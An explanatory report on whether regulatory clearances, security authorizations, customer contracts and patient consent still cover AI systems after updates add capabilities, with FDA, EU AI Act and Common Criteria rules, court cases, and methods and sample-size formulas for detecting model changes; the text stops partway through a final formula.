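# When an approved system gains new AI capabilities: does the old consent or authorization still hold?

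## What an approval covers and how updates outgrow it

Most important software needs someone's permission before it is used. A regulator clears a program that reads X-rays, a security officer signs off on a payroll database, a company buys an office suite under a contract, and a patient agrees to let a clinic record an appointment. An approval here means any permission that a system depends on. Whoever gives it judges the system's version, purpose, data, access and limits as they stand that day. The record of those facts is the baseline, and later changes can be measured only against it.

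Some updates to an approved system just repair faults. Others are capability additions, which let the system do something that it could not do, or that nobody had enabled, when it was approved. Capability accretion is the gradual build-up of capabilities over a series of updates, and it is harder to notice because no single step looks large. AI systems can gain capabilities in many ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, fresh data, connections to new tools and changes to the scaffolding (the ordinary code around a model), any of which can alter the risks and leave earlier safety evidence out of date. If the old approval no longer covers the system, the remedy is re-approval, a fresh decision made with knowledge of the change by whoever gave the original approval.

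### A version, a use or a level of risk

Whether an approval still holds after an update depends first on what it covers. Some approvals cover a single version of a product, as do certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate issued for v1.0 does not cover even v1.0.1. The size of the change makes no difference at this stage. Common Criteria (2004) classes a product as "changed" whether it is a new release, contains only bug fixes, or is software that has merely moved to a different hardware platform. A maintenance process can then bring the changed version under the old certificate.

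Other approvals attach to a use. Device law relies heavily on the maker's account of what a product is for, known as the intended use in American law and the intended purpose in European law. The fitness-wearable company WHOOP told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its Blood Pressure Insights feature fell under an exemption for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA disagreed and sent WHOOP a warning letter in July 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025), the agency reasoned that the feature relates to diagnosing a disease or condition and that WHOOP's marketing implied a causal link between a blood pressure reading and wellness.

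None of that reasoning depended on a version number. Yet when the FDA closed the matter in June 2026, it limited its decision to one version of the product. WHOOP had by then changed the product and its labelling, and the agency had updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products. In the closing letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency said that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the product "as modified", and that the letter did not extend to other modifications. This is weaker than a clearance, but it shows that a single decision can be tied to both a product's use and its version.

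An approval can also attach to a level of risk. US federal agencies run their information systems under an authorization to operate. NIST's glossary entry, *authorization to operate*, describes this as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation, given an agreed set of security and privacy controls. Such an approval can still cover a new version if the controls still work and the risk is no greater, but it can stop covering an unchanged version if conditions around it change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a claim that a robot is fit for deployment covers one combination of version, task, environment and authority, and can lapse "without an obvious failure" when the network, the users or the known hazards change.

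Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a case in which these ways of looking at an approval give different answers. A hospital's emergency department uses a certified AI system to sort patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak hits older patients hardest, so the provider retrains the model on new hospital data in overnight updates for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is "the same". Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, which would be expensive. The provider has sold licences to twelve institutions.

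If the approval covers a version of the triage tool, it lapsed on the first night of retraining. If it covers a use, it still holds, since the tool still sorts patients by priority. If it covers a level of risk, the answer is unclear, because accuracy held but the explanations stopped helping in conversations with patients' families. Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same only while it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same overall success in meeting them. The new constraints and explanations therefore make the triage tool a different system unless the provider had planned for them. Taken literally, the test is very strict, since even meeting the requirements better would make the tool a different system. The EU AI Act is looser. It requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects a high-risk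 system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose.

### Who gives the approval

There are four kinds of approval. A regulator decides on the public's behalf whether a product may go on sale or stay on sale. The organization that uses the system decides whether to run it and is responsible for the risk. The customer agrees to a contract with the supplier. The person whose data or care the system affects consents or refuses for themselves. A hospital is often both the organization and the customer, but its internal sign-off and its contract are separate decisions with separate terms, and one can outlast the other.

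Office software doesn't need a device regulator's clearance, so the customer's agreement is the main form of approval. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised the annual price of a Personal plan from $109 to $159. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) later took the company to court. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. It also alleges that the emails left out a "Classic" plan, without Copilot and at the old price, which subscribers could find only by starting to cancel.

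Britain has a similar dispute. Microsoft gave existing subscribers the new features automatically from January 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 27 July 2026. The CMA plans to spend the rest of the year gathering information and evidence, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026). Both authorities are concerned with what customers knew about their options, not with whether Copilot works well or safely.

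Patients are in a weaker position than subscribers because they may not learn that there was anything to agree to. KPBS (2025) reported on a lawsuit by Jose Saucedo, a patient at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in California, over an AI note-taking app made by the company Abridge. Saucedo says he learned that the app had recorded his July appointment only when he read his medical notes. The suit also alleges that the app wrote in patients' charts that they had consented. California law requires every party's consent to the recording of a confidential conversation. TechTarget reported that patients filed a similar proposed class action against the health systems Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026. The allegations in both suits are unproven, and they concern a newly adopted tool, not an update. But an update that switched on recording in software a clinic already had would raise the same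 problem, because the clinic's decision to use it would not count as the patient's consent.

A single update can therefore stay within one approval and exceed another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital that links AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and the sensitivity of its alarms depends on that risk rating. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent population. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and probably needs no new assessment, because a change control plan declared in advance covers it. But the ward system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from the ones it was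 tested with, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The first system's regulatory approval still holds, but the hospital's decision to run the two together assumed a compatibility that may no longer exist.

### How new capability arrives

Only some capability additions look like additions. There are five common routes, and most of the examples below come from CERRE's hypothetical cases.

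- A new feature switched on: Microsoft adds Copilot to subscriptions that people already hold.
- A new model behind an unchanged interface: the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the general-purpose AI model underneath (one that can perform many tasks and be built into many systems) with a newer version, and the tool's predictive accuracy shifts significantly.
- New tools or the power to act: the provider of a chat assistant adds planning and the use of external tools, so that it can carry out work with much less supervision.
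- Access to new data: a retailer feeds its hiring tool the performance reviews and attendance records of existing staff.
- A setting or safeguard changed: the retailer's HR department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own configuration screen, with no change to the code.

The last of these may add no new technical ability, but it counts because limits are part of the baseline, and relaxing one can enable something the approval had prevented. CERRE also lists organizational changes, such as a different arrangement for human oversight, among those that can alter a system's risks.

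Makers usually announce a new feature when they switch it on, though not always candidly, but they may replace a model without telling users at all. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how this affects users. People learn from experience when to trust a system and where it is weak, and after an update they may still rely on what they learned from an earlier version. The information they need may not exist, may sit in technical documents they never see, or may be too detailed to use, as when a clinician has no time to read update notes during acute care. Many of the changes that cause this problem are permissible and trigger no new assessment. An update can therefore be legally covered and still leave users' trust without a sound basis, so a maker who has kept within the rules may still owe users an explanation.

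CERRE observes that a chat assistant connected to an organization's internal systems may begin contributing to hiring or other sensitive decisions, although nobody deployed it for that. A general-purpose assistant has usually never had an initial assessment that fixed its purpose, so there is no official baseline to compare the new use against.

### Capability, feature, purpose and performance

A capability is something the system can do. A feature is a function as the maker packages and presents it. Release notes describe features, so they are an unreliable guide to what an approval now has to cover. They can leave out capabilities added by replacing a model, which may come without any new feature, and they can include a redesigned menu that adds no capability worth assessing.

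A system's purpose can change even when its software does not. In one of CERRE's cases, a company licenses a general chat system and, without changing it technically, uses it to build a tool that filters and ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company has given the system a purpose that EU law treats as high-risk, and becomes responsible for the resulting system as its provider.

An ordinary performance gain makes a system better at the same task, as when a risk score becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Most such gains don't affect an approval, but the surgical example shows that they can be harmful, and some are a different kind of change. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers AI that helps government agencies decide claims. A model that relied heavily on a claimant's work history might, after retraining, rely on medical evidence instead. It would still handle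 the same claims for the same agency, but the agency would in effect have changed its rule. The paper's tests for a material change are based on effects: whether approval rates move, different factors drive the outputs, some groups fare differently, and the system's structure has changed.

### Why a patch is not a diagnosis

A security patch and a new diagnostic function both produce a new version, so an approval tied strictly to versions lapses in either case. This strictness is useful because it prevents a maker from labeling a large change a small one. But a patch normally restores the approved condition, and most of the earlier evidence still applies to the patched product. If every patch needed a full review, known weaknesses would stay open during the review. Notices about every trivial change would also bury the important ones, an overload that Ferrario and Hatherley warn against.

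A new diagnostic function makes a claim that nobody has assessed. It can miss a disease or report one that is not there, and tests of the earlier product did not measure how often. *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*, from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, requires developers to assess how significant each update is and consider whether they need to reapply for approval. The MHRA adds that new functions and claims may turn a digital product outside device law into a medical device, and that developers should check this before releasing the update. In the EU, makers must tell the body that certified a device about any change that may affect its safety or performance, and that body decides whether a new assessment is necessary, as Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains. In each case,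 the effect of the change matters more than what the maker calls it, so a "patch" that also alters a diagnostic threshold should get the scrutiny that a threshold change requires.

Different facts about the same update matter under each body of law. Under device law, the question is whether the change alters what the product is for, or could affect its safety or performance enough to need a new review. Under contract law, it is whether the terms the customer accepted allow the supplier to add this capability in this way. Under data protection law, it is whether the new use of personal data is compatible with the purpose the organization collected it for.

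These questions can't be answered until someone has recorded the baseline and found out what changed. The next step is to check the change against each set of rules that applies, including the EU AI Act and any security authorization. The review then takes in earlier updates, since a change that looks minor compared with last month's version may look large compared with the approved one. If an approval no longer covers the system, the last step is to go back to whoever gave it and ask again.

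## Recording what was approved and finding out what changed

A deployer, meaning an organization that uses a system under its own authority, can find most of the information for the baseline on the day of purchase, though it is usually spread across several departments. The instructions for use give the maker's account of the system's purpose and limits. The contract describes the product the deployer agreed to buy. The data protection assessment sets out which personal data the system uses and why, and the security file lists the permissions and connections that a security officer accepted. A baseline record brings together the main facts from all four, along with the date of each approval and who gave it.

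EU law will eventually make the instructions for high-risk systems more useful. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online text of the AI Act's transparency rule, requires them to include human oversight measures and any changes the provider planned at the first conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Until then, a deployer may have to ask the vendor for its planned changes. Public bodies and some private deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment covers the intended use, its frequency and the people affected, and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers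 must update it when things change.

Here is how a hospital might fill in the record for an imaginary tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and picks a department for each.

| Field | Entry for the referral tool | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Product release 4.2, plus the exact identifier of the model underneath | Vendor, system logs |
| Purpose | Choose a department for each letter | Instructions for use, contract |
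| Users | Booking clerks | Instructions for use, security file |
| Data | Text of the letters only; no training on them by the vendor | Data protection assessment, contract |
| Tools and access | Reads the referral inbox; no access to patient records | Security file |
| Human checks | A clerk confirms every choice | Instructions for use, staff procedures |
| Excluded uses | Judging urgency, suggesting a diagnosis, replying to patients | Instructions for use, notes of the approval decision |
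| Performance and settings | 92% correct on a saved set of letters; confidence cut-off | Acceptance test, settings screen |

Ferrario's checklist for auditors includes many of these fields and adds the pass mark for each measure, known limitations and past incidents. The excluded uses need the most care when the product contains a general-purpose model. Ferrario points out that ChatGPT's technical function, generating text, stays the same whether someone uses it as a therapist or as a reviewer of scientific papers. A purpose like "answers questions" doesn't rule out any use, so the record has to name the uses that nobody approved.

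The performance field can mislead if the vendor retrains the model for each customer or each update. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that none reported how often training fails. They also trained one model repeatedly on the same task, varying only the random seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required score, and several did little better than chance. A hospital should ask how often retraining produces a model that falls below the required score, and should test the model it receives.

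### When an updated system is still the same one

In a paper on identity, Ferrario reads the AI Act as implicitly answering an old puzzle about how much a thing can change before it becomes another thing. The conformity assessment fixes the system's purpose and requirements, and the provider then monitors whether the system still meets them. The system keeps its legal identity through changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance, but a substantial modification makes it a new system in law.

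Taken literally, Ferrario's own test is very strict. It becomes more workable if the provider groups results into a few broad levels and ignores small movements within a level. In a toy example from Ferrario and Hatherley, accuracy above 0.9 earns the top level. With that cut-off, the referral tool would lose its level if accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but not if it fell by more, from 97% to 91%. Any cut-off has this problem, so the baseline should include the actual figures as well as the level. Someone also has to choose the cut-offs and decide how much each measure counts. Ferrario accepts that these choices will differ between systems and wants providers to declare and justify them.

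It can also be unclear whether two copies of a product are the same system. Ferrario imagines a vendor that offers two airports biometric systems with the same underlying models and accuracy, but one is faster and more expensive. Officials consider them the same system because passengers are queuing anyway, and the vendor disagrees. The AI Act has no explicit test for deciding who is right. The same problem arises when a vendor offers a deployer test results from another customer's site. In the emergency-department case described earlier, the hospital's engineers had altered their own copy, so results from it might not hold for other licensees. The baseline therefore has to describe the specific installation as well as the product.

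### Update opacity

A permitted update can cause what Ferrario and Hatherley call update opacity, where expert users can't explain why the current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input. A single version can also be hard to understand, but update opacity appears only when someone compares versions.

They list seven kinds of change to high-risk systems. Some entries describe a change's legal status: a new intended purpose, an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change assessed in advance. The rest describe where the change happens:

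- software dependencies and versions
- training and testing data, and the way the provider processes them
- risk controls and alert thresholds, often revised after monitoring
- human oversight, explanations, the interface and the instructions

One update can belong under several headings. For example, upgrading a software library is a dependency change, and it is also a substantial modification if it unexpectedly affects compliance. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for changes than for classifying them.

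They propose that the provider measure several aspects of the system at deployment, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and measure them again after each update. The provider would add up the differences from the deployment values and tell users once the total passes a set threshold, even if the system is still within its approved limits. Because every comparison is with the deployment values, a series of small changes can also pass the threshold.

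Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a stroke triage system that has run for eight months. New scanner firmware changes the images, so the provider retrains the model, and overall performance improves slightly. But the system now recommends transfer to a specialist center more often for some elderly patients. They would put a short banner on the triage screen saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, and keep a fuller log for auditors. Without these, a doctor who doesn't know about the update might keep a patient who needed a transfer. The provider could show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital could show that it trained its staff at deployment, but neither could show that the doctor knew what had changed.

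The stroke case is hypothetical, and whoever applies the rule sets the threshold. The rule can also miss new capabilities. For example, an update that lets the referral tool write to patient records might not change any measured value.

### Ways of finding out, and what each one misses

Vendor notices are the easiest way to find out what changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined model providers' documents on how they change and retire models. Notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and providers can edit the documents that set them. In both cases where Facchini could check a promised period, the provider had missed it. A customer can negotiate a contract clause that requires notice, but the vendor still decides which changes are worth mentioning.

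Many changes also happen outside the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists several things a provider can alter while the model stays the same: system prompts (standing instructions to the model), safety filters, document retrieval, tool access and request routing. Of these, tool access is the most important to monitor for new capabilities.

Release notes cover launches better than changes to existing products. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored published release notes or changelogs, but only two explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven that run both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. The notes are still worth reading if someone is assigned to read them. The law firm Marks & Clerk suggests naming someone responsible for vendor changes and letting release notes trigger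 a review of the organization's AI inventory, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

Pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model by its exact identifier. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats reliance on an alias as a design fault, because behavior can change with no edit to the customer's code. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. But pinning only postpones the change. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers typically retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release, and recommends treating the move to a successor as a separate release.

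Even a model pinned to a dated version may change its behavior. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the test a year later. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same route. Facchini sent identical prompts to the fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths of its original size. Facchini suspects a change in how the provider delivers the model but can't prove it, partly because the 2025 test didn't log which version had answered. The remedy is to log the version with every response, although Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify that the model answering is the one described in the provider's safety report.

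Automatic monitors can catch changes that nobody announced. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 services. The method is sensitive and costs cents a year, but it can't identify what changed. When the researchers asked four providers for details, two didn't reply and two declined to give any. The method also works only on services that reveal these probabilities, which were just 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway.

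*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in an AI service from its answers alone. The method sends a fixed set of prompts to the service every few hours and tests whether the spread of answers has shifted. The company confirmed that one alarm came from a change of hardware after a machine failed. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not evidence of a new capability. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't query the model underneath, so it would have to run such checks on the product or ask the vendor to run them.

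Comparing permissions and data flows with the baseline is the check most likely to expose a new connection. TechTarget warns that an AI update can bring in a company that the customer never evaluated and has no contract with. Marks & Clerk gives the example of a note-taking app that starts sending transcripts to another firm's language model to produce action items. A customer can list the accounts, folders and outside services that the software now uses and compare them with the security file. The customer can't see what data the vendor passes on from its own servers, so it also needs the vendor's current list of subcontractors. Comparing permissions will not reveal a new model that has the same permissions as the old one.

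### Repeating a fixed set of cases

Most deployers check performance mainly by rerunning a saved set of cases after every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen set, including core tasks and past failures, that the deployer reruns when the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the underlying documents change. The deployer looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, and the new wording doesn't have to match the old.

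The set has to be large enough to separate a real decline from luck. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether an update has pushed the referral tool's accuracy from 92% down to 88%. With 100 letters for each version, chance alone typically moves the gap by about four points, so the result would mean little. The hospital must first choose how often it can accept being wrong. At 5% significance, it will raise a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. At 80% power, it will catch a real fall of this size four times in five. The number of independent cases needed for each version is then:

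n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two numbers are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The term in square brackets measures how much chance affects the scores, and here it equals 0.0736 + 0.1056, or 0.1792. Multiplying that by 7.85 and dividing by 0.0016 gives about 880 letters per version, or 1,760 in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller declines take far more letters to detect. A fall from 92% to 90% would take about 3,200 letters per version.

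Running both versions on the same letters, called pairing, can sharply reduce the number needed. Both versions tend to fail on difficult letters and succeed on easy ones, so much of the random variation cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports this pattern among similar models, and two releases of one product are often similar. Kotawala's version of the formula, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the bracket, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results. About 450 letters are enough if ρ is 0.5, and about 190 if the new version repeats every old mistake and adds new ones. If the results are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number. Across 40 comparisons of public models, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15.

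Pairing only works if the hospital still has the old version's answers. The vendor may withdraw that version before anyone compares the two, so the baseline record should include the answers along with the letters. The letters should also be independent of one another, because fifty letters about the same few patients carry less information than fifty about different people. If the letters aren't independent, the formula will give too low a number.

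A paired test also shows which cases changed. A four-point fall could mean that 4% of letters are newly wrong, or that 12% are newly wrong and 8% newly right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. Negative flips can occur even when the average improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging search results and found a 6.7% regression rate with one prompt after an upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. If the referral tool's negative flips were mostly letters about children, the hospital would have a serious problem regardless of the average.

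Some flips are noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the same version of a model gave a different result on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. The hospital can measure its own rate by running the approved version twice at the start, then compare later flips against that rate.

### Looking for abilities that nobody tested

The saved letters test only whether the referral tool picks the right department. If the tool gained the ability to judge urgency, it could still route every letter correctly, and the test would not reveal the change.

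The hospital can check directly for new abilities by trying the excluded uses. Using test accounts and invented letters, it asks the tool to rank letters by urgency, suggest a diagnosis and draft a reply to a patient. It should do this at approval and again after each update. Without the test at approval, it can't tell whether an ability is new or was already present in the underlying general-purpose model. It should also vary the wording of its requests, because a single refusal is weak evidence that the tool can't do the task. Even 30 independent failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

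The hospital should also list what the product now offers and compare it with the list made at approval. Both lists should cover controls (buttons and administrator settings), tools (anything the software can search, call or change) and outputs (new fields, files, messages and recipients). A new "urgency" column in the results or a new setting for automatic replies would be easy to spot. A new ability with no control of its own, such as answering questions about drug doses in an existing chat box, is harder to spot. Testing the excluded uses might reveal it, but only if someone had thought to exclude it. The clerks who use the tool every day may notice first, so they need someone to report new behavior to.

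## Testing the change under medical device law

Under American device law, the maker first judges whether an update needs a new review. If it decides not, it writes down why, keeps the analysis on file and releases the software. The FDA may not see the analysis unless an inspector asks for it. Hospitals should ask the vendor for it too, because it ought to show which earlier version the maker used for comparison and which new risks it considered.

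The test for a change depends on how the device reached the market. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually file a 510(k), a notification showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (its "predicate"). The FDA then clears the device. If there is no predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the device as a new type. Makers of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which they must prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. After approval, a change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the PMA application. A change to a cleared device, or to most De Novo devices, needs a new submission only if that effect could be significant.

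That rule is in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), and FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply it to software. A maker needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change to the intended use. Because the rule covers changes that "could" have a significant effect, a maker whose risk assessment finds that such an effect is possible must submit even if test results are good. An unexpected test result should make the maker reconsider a decision not to submit.

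A maker will probably need a new 510(k) even if it changes its software to improve clinical outcomes significantly or to reduce a known risk. The review delays the updates that patients would most want, but without it nobody outside the company would have checked that the improvement is real.

The FDA has no procedure for amending an existing 510(k), so a maker whose change falls outside it must submit a new one. A shorter version, the Special 510(k), may be enough if the intended use and the fundamental technology stay the same. Either way, the maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

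### Four questions about a software change

The 2017 guidance isn't binding, but the FDA still lists it as final. It sets out four questions for the maker to answer about each change and then about all the changes together. The maker compares the changed device with the most recently cleared version, even if there have been other releases since.

**Does the change only strengthen security?** If so, and if it has no other effect on the device, the maker probably only needs to document it. One of the FDA's examples is a device that gains encryption for its configuration file, a passcode for remote users and a timeout. The maker still has to check for side effects and, if it finds any, move on to the other questions.

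**Does the change only restore the cleared specification?** Two of the FDA's examples involve almost the same fault. A laboratory analyzer keeps records of its chemical reagents in a table and, when the table is full, merges new records with old ones instead of overwriting them. In the first example, the cause is a coding error. The fix makes the software meet its original specification, so the manufacturer documents the change. In the second, the requirement itself was worded incorrectly. The fix needs a new database and a new specification, so the manufacturer has to go on to the next question.

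The FDA also mentions features that were in the cleared specification but that the maker never built. Adding one later calls for a proper analysis of risk and performance, so the maker can't treat it as a repair just because it was in the original paperwork.

**Does the change affect a serious risk, or the safeguards against one?** The maker will likely need a new 510(k) if the change creates or alters a hazard or one of its causes, the harm could be serious, and nothing in the cleared device already keeps that risk acceptably low. Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. The maker judges the severity before counting the effect of any new safeguard.

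The example in the FDA's guidance that comes closest to adding a capability is a brain monitor. The FDA had cleared the monitor with two numerical measures of the brain's electrical activity, and the maker adds a third. The intended use is still to monitor brain activity, but the maker has to make a new submission to the FDA because the new calculation can go wrong in a way that the old ones couldn't, and a wrong figure might lead a doctor to a misdiagnosis. In another example, the maker removes one of the two original measures because customers weren't using it. That creates no new risk, so the maker moves on to the next question in the guidance.

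Changes to safeguards are treated similarly. A surgical robot stops moving if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the maker widens the permitted movement at the tip of the instrument to reduce false stops, it needs a new 510(k), even if its own analysis found the wider limit safe. If it instead reduces false stops by improving the movement calculation, and the robot still meets the old limit, it doesn't need one under this question. Replacing an infusion pump's single blockage alarm with two more specific alarms also requires a submission, because the alarm protects the patient.

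**Could the change significantly affect clinical function?** The FDA compares two ways of making a laboratory analyzer faster. Shortening the samples' reaction time raises output by 20% but could change the results, so the maker must submit a new 510(k). Moving samples through the machine more quickly raises output by 5% and doesn't affect the chemistry, so the maker can normally just document the change. Enhancing an algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care also requires a new 510(k), because it alters which events the device detects.

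That last example covers much of medical AI, since retraining a diagnostic model is usually meant to change what it detects. The FDA also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a submission even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because a rewrite can affect performance indirectly. The warning predates today's large language models, but it fits the case where a vendor replaces the model and leaves the interface unchanged. Showing that the new model is as accurate as the old one wouldn't settle whether the change needs a submission.

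These questions don't cover a direct change to the intended use. For that, makers use a companion document, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). The questions also require a cleared device for comparison, and the maker of a note-taking assistant that has never been a medical device doesn't have one.

Even when a change needs no submission, the maker must review, test and record it under the FDA's quality system rules. On 2 February 2026, the agency replaced most of its own text in those rules with an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the reform doesn't affect which changes need a submission.

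### Authorizing changes in advance

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their models, and many of those updates would need a new 510(k) under the four questions. Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. Under *Predetermined change control plans for devices* in the U.S. Code, a change to an approved device needs no supplement if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has approved. A parallel provision covers cleared devices. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that the plan is optional and that the section applies to every type of device.

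Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change", so a maker can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it later. According to the U.S. Code, the FDA may also require certain labeling, set performance requirements for the planned changes, and require the maker to send a notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

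FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance on writing a plan for an AI device. It calls for the plan to describe the changes, set out a method for making and testing them, and assess their impact. The December 2024 edition explains each part at length.

The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance it expects from each. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, all of them testable, so "improve the model" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether software or people will implement the changes. It must say whether every customer will get the same version. A model that adapts to each hospital can become many slightly different devices, and the maker must explain in the plan what would justify each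 local change.

The *modification protocol* sets out the method for each change on the list. It has four components:

- how the maker will collect data and keep the test data separate from the training data
- how it will retrain the model, and what will trigger retraining
- how it will measure performance, with pass marks fixed in advance
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards

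Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Otherwise a model can score well by learning patterns specific to a few hospitals.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, then considers how the changes might interact and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together, for example if one widens the range of scanners that a tool accepts while the other retrains it on images from the old scanners only.

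Three types of change are generally suitable for a plan. The maker can improve measured performance by retraining on new data of the same kind, or extend the inputs, for instance to another brand of scanner. In some cases it can tailor the device to a group of patients within the population the FDA has already considered. But every change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the "indications for use" (roughly, the condition and the patients the device is for) are too hard to judge in advance. There may be exceptions, such as naming an additional component that works with the device, but a new diagnostic function will rarely be suitable.

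If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. Releasing a significant change outside the plan without a new submission would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

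The maker should state in the labeling that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorized plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. The FDA recommends that, as changes go live, the maker describe them, summarize current performance and the data behind the update, and explain how it will tell users about changes, perhaps through a version history. A public summary should cover the planned changes and the tests they must pass, though the maker can leave out trade secrets.

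In its list of questions for makers, the FDA asks whether users will be able to read the new labeling before an update or opt out of the update, but the list doesn't require makers to allow either. The FDA also asks whether the maker will rerun old patient data on the new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. A hospital that wants any of these commitments would be wise to put them in the contract.

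### Retraining a patient monitor

One of the FDA's worked examples is intensive care software that analyzes heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The authorized plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) must not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

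The maker has to show this statistically. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies, the new version catches 89%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If the maker tests each version on n separate emergencies, the largest loss that the results can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about:

(p₁ − p₂) + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

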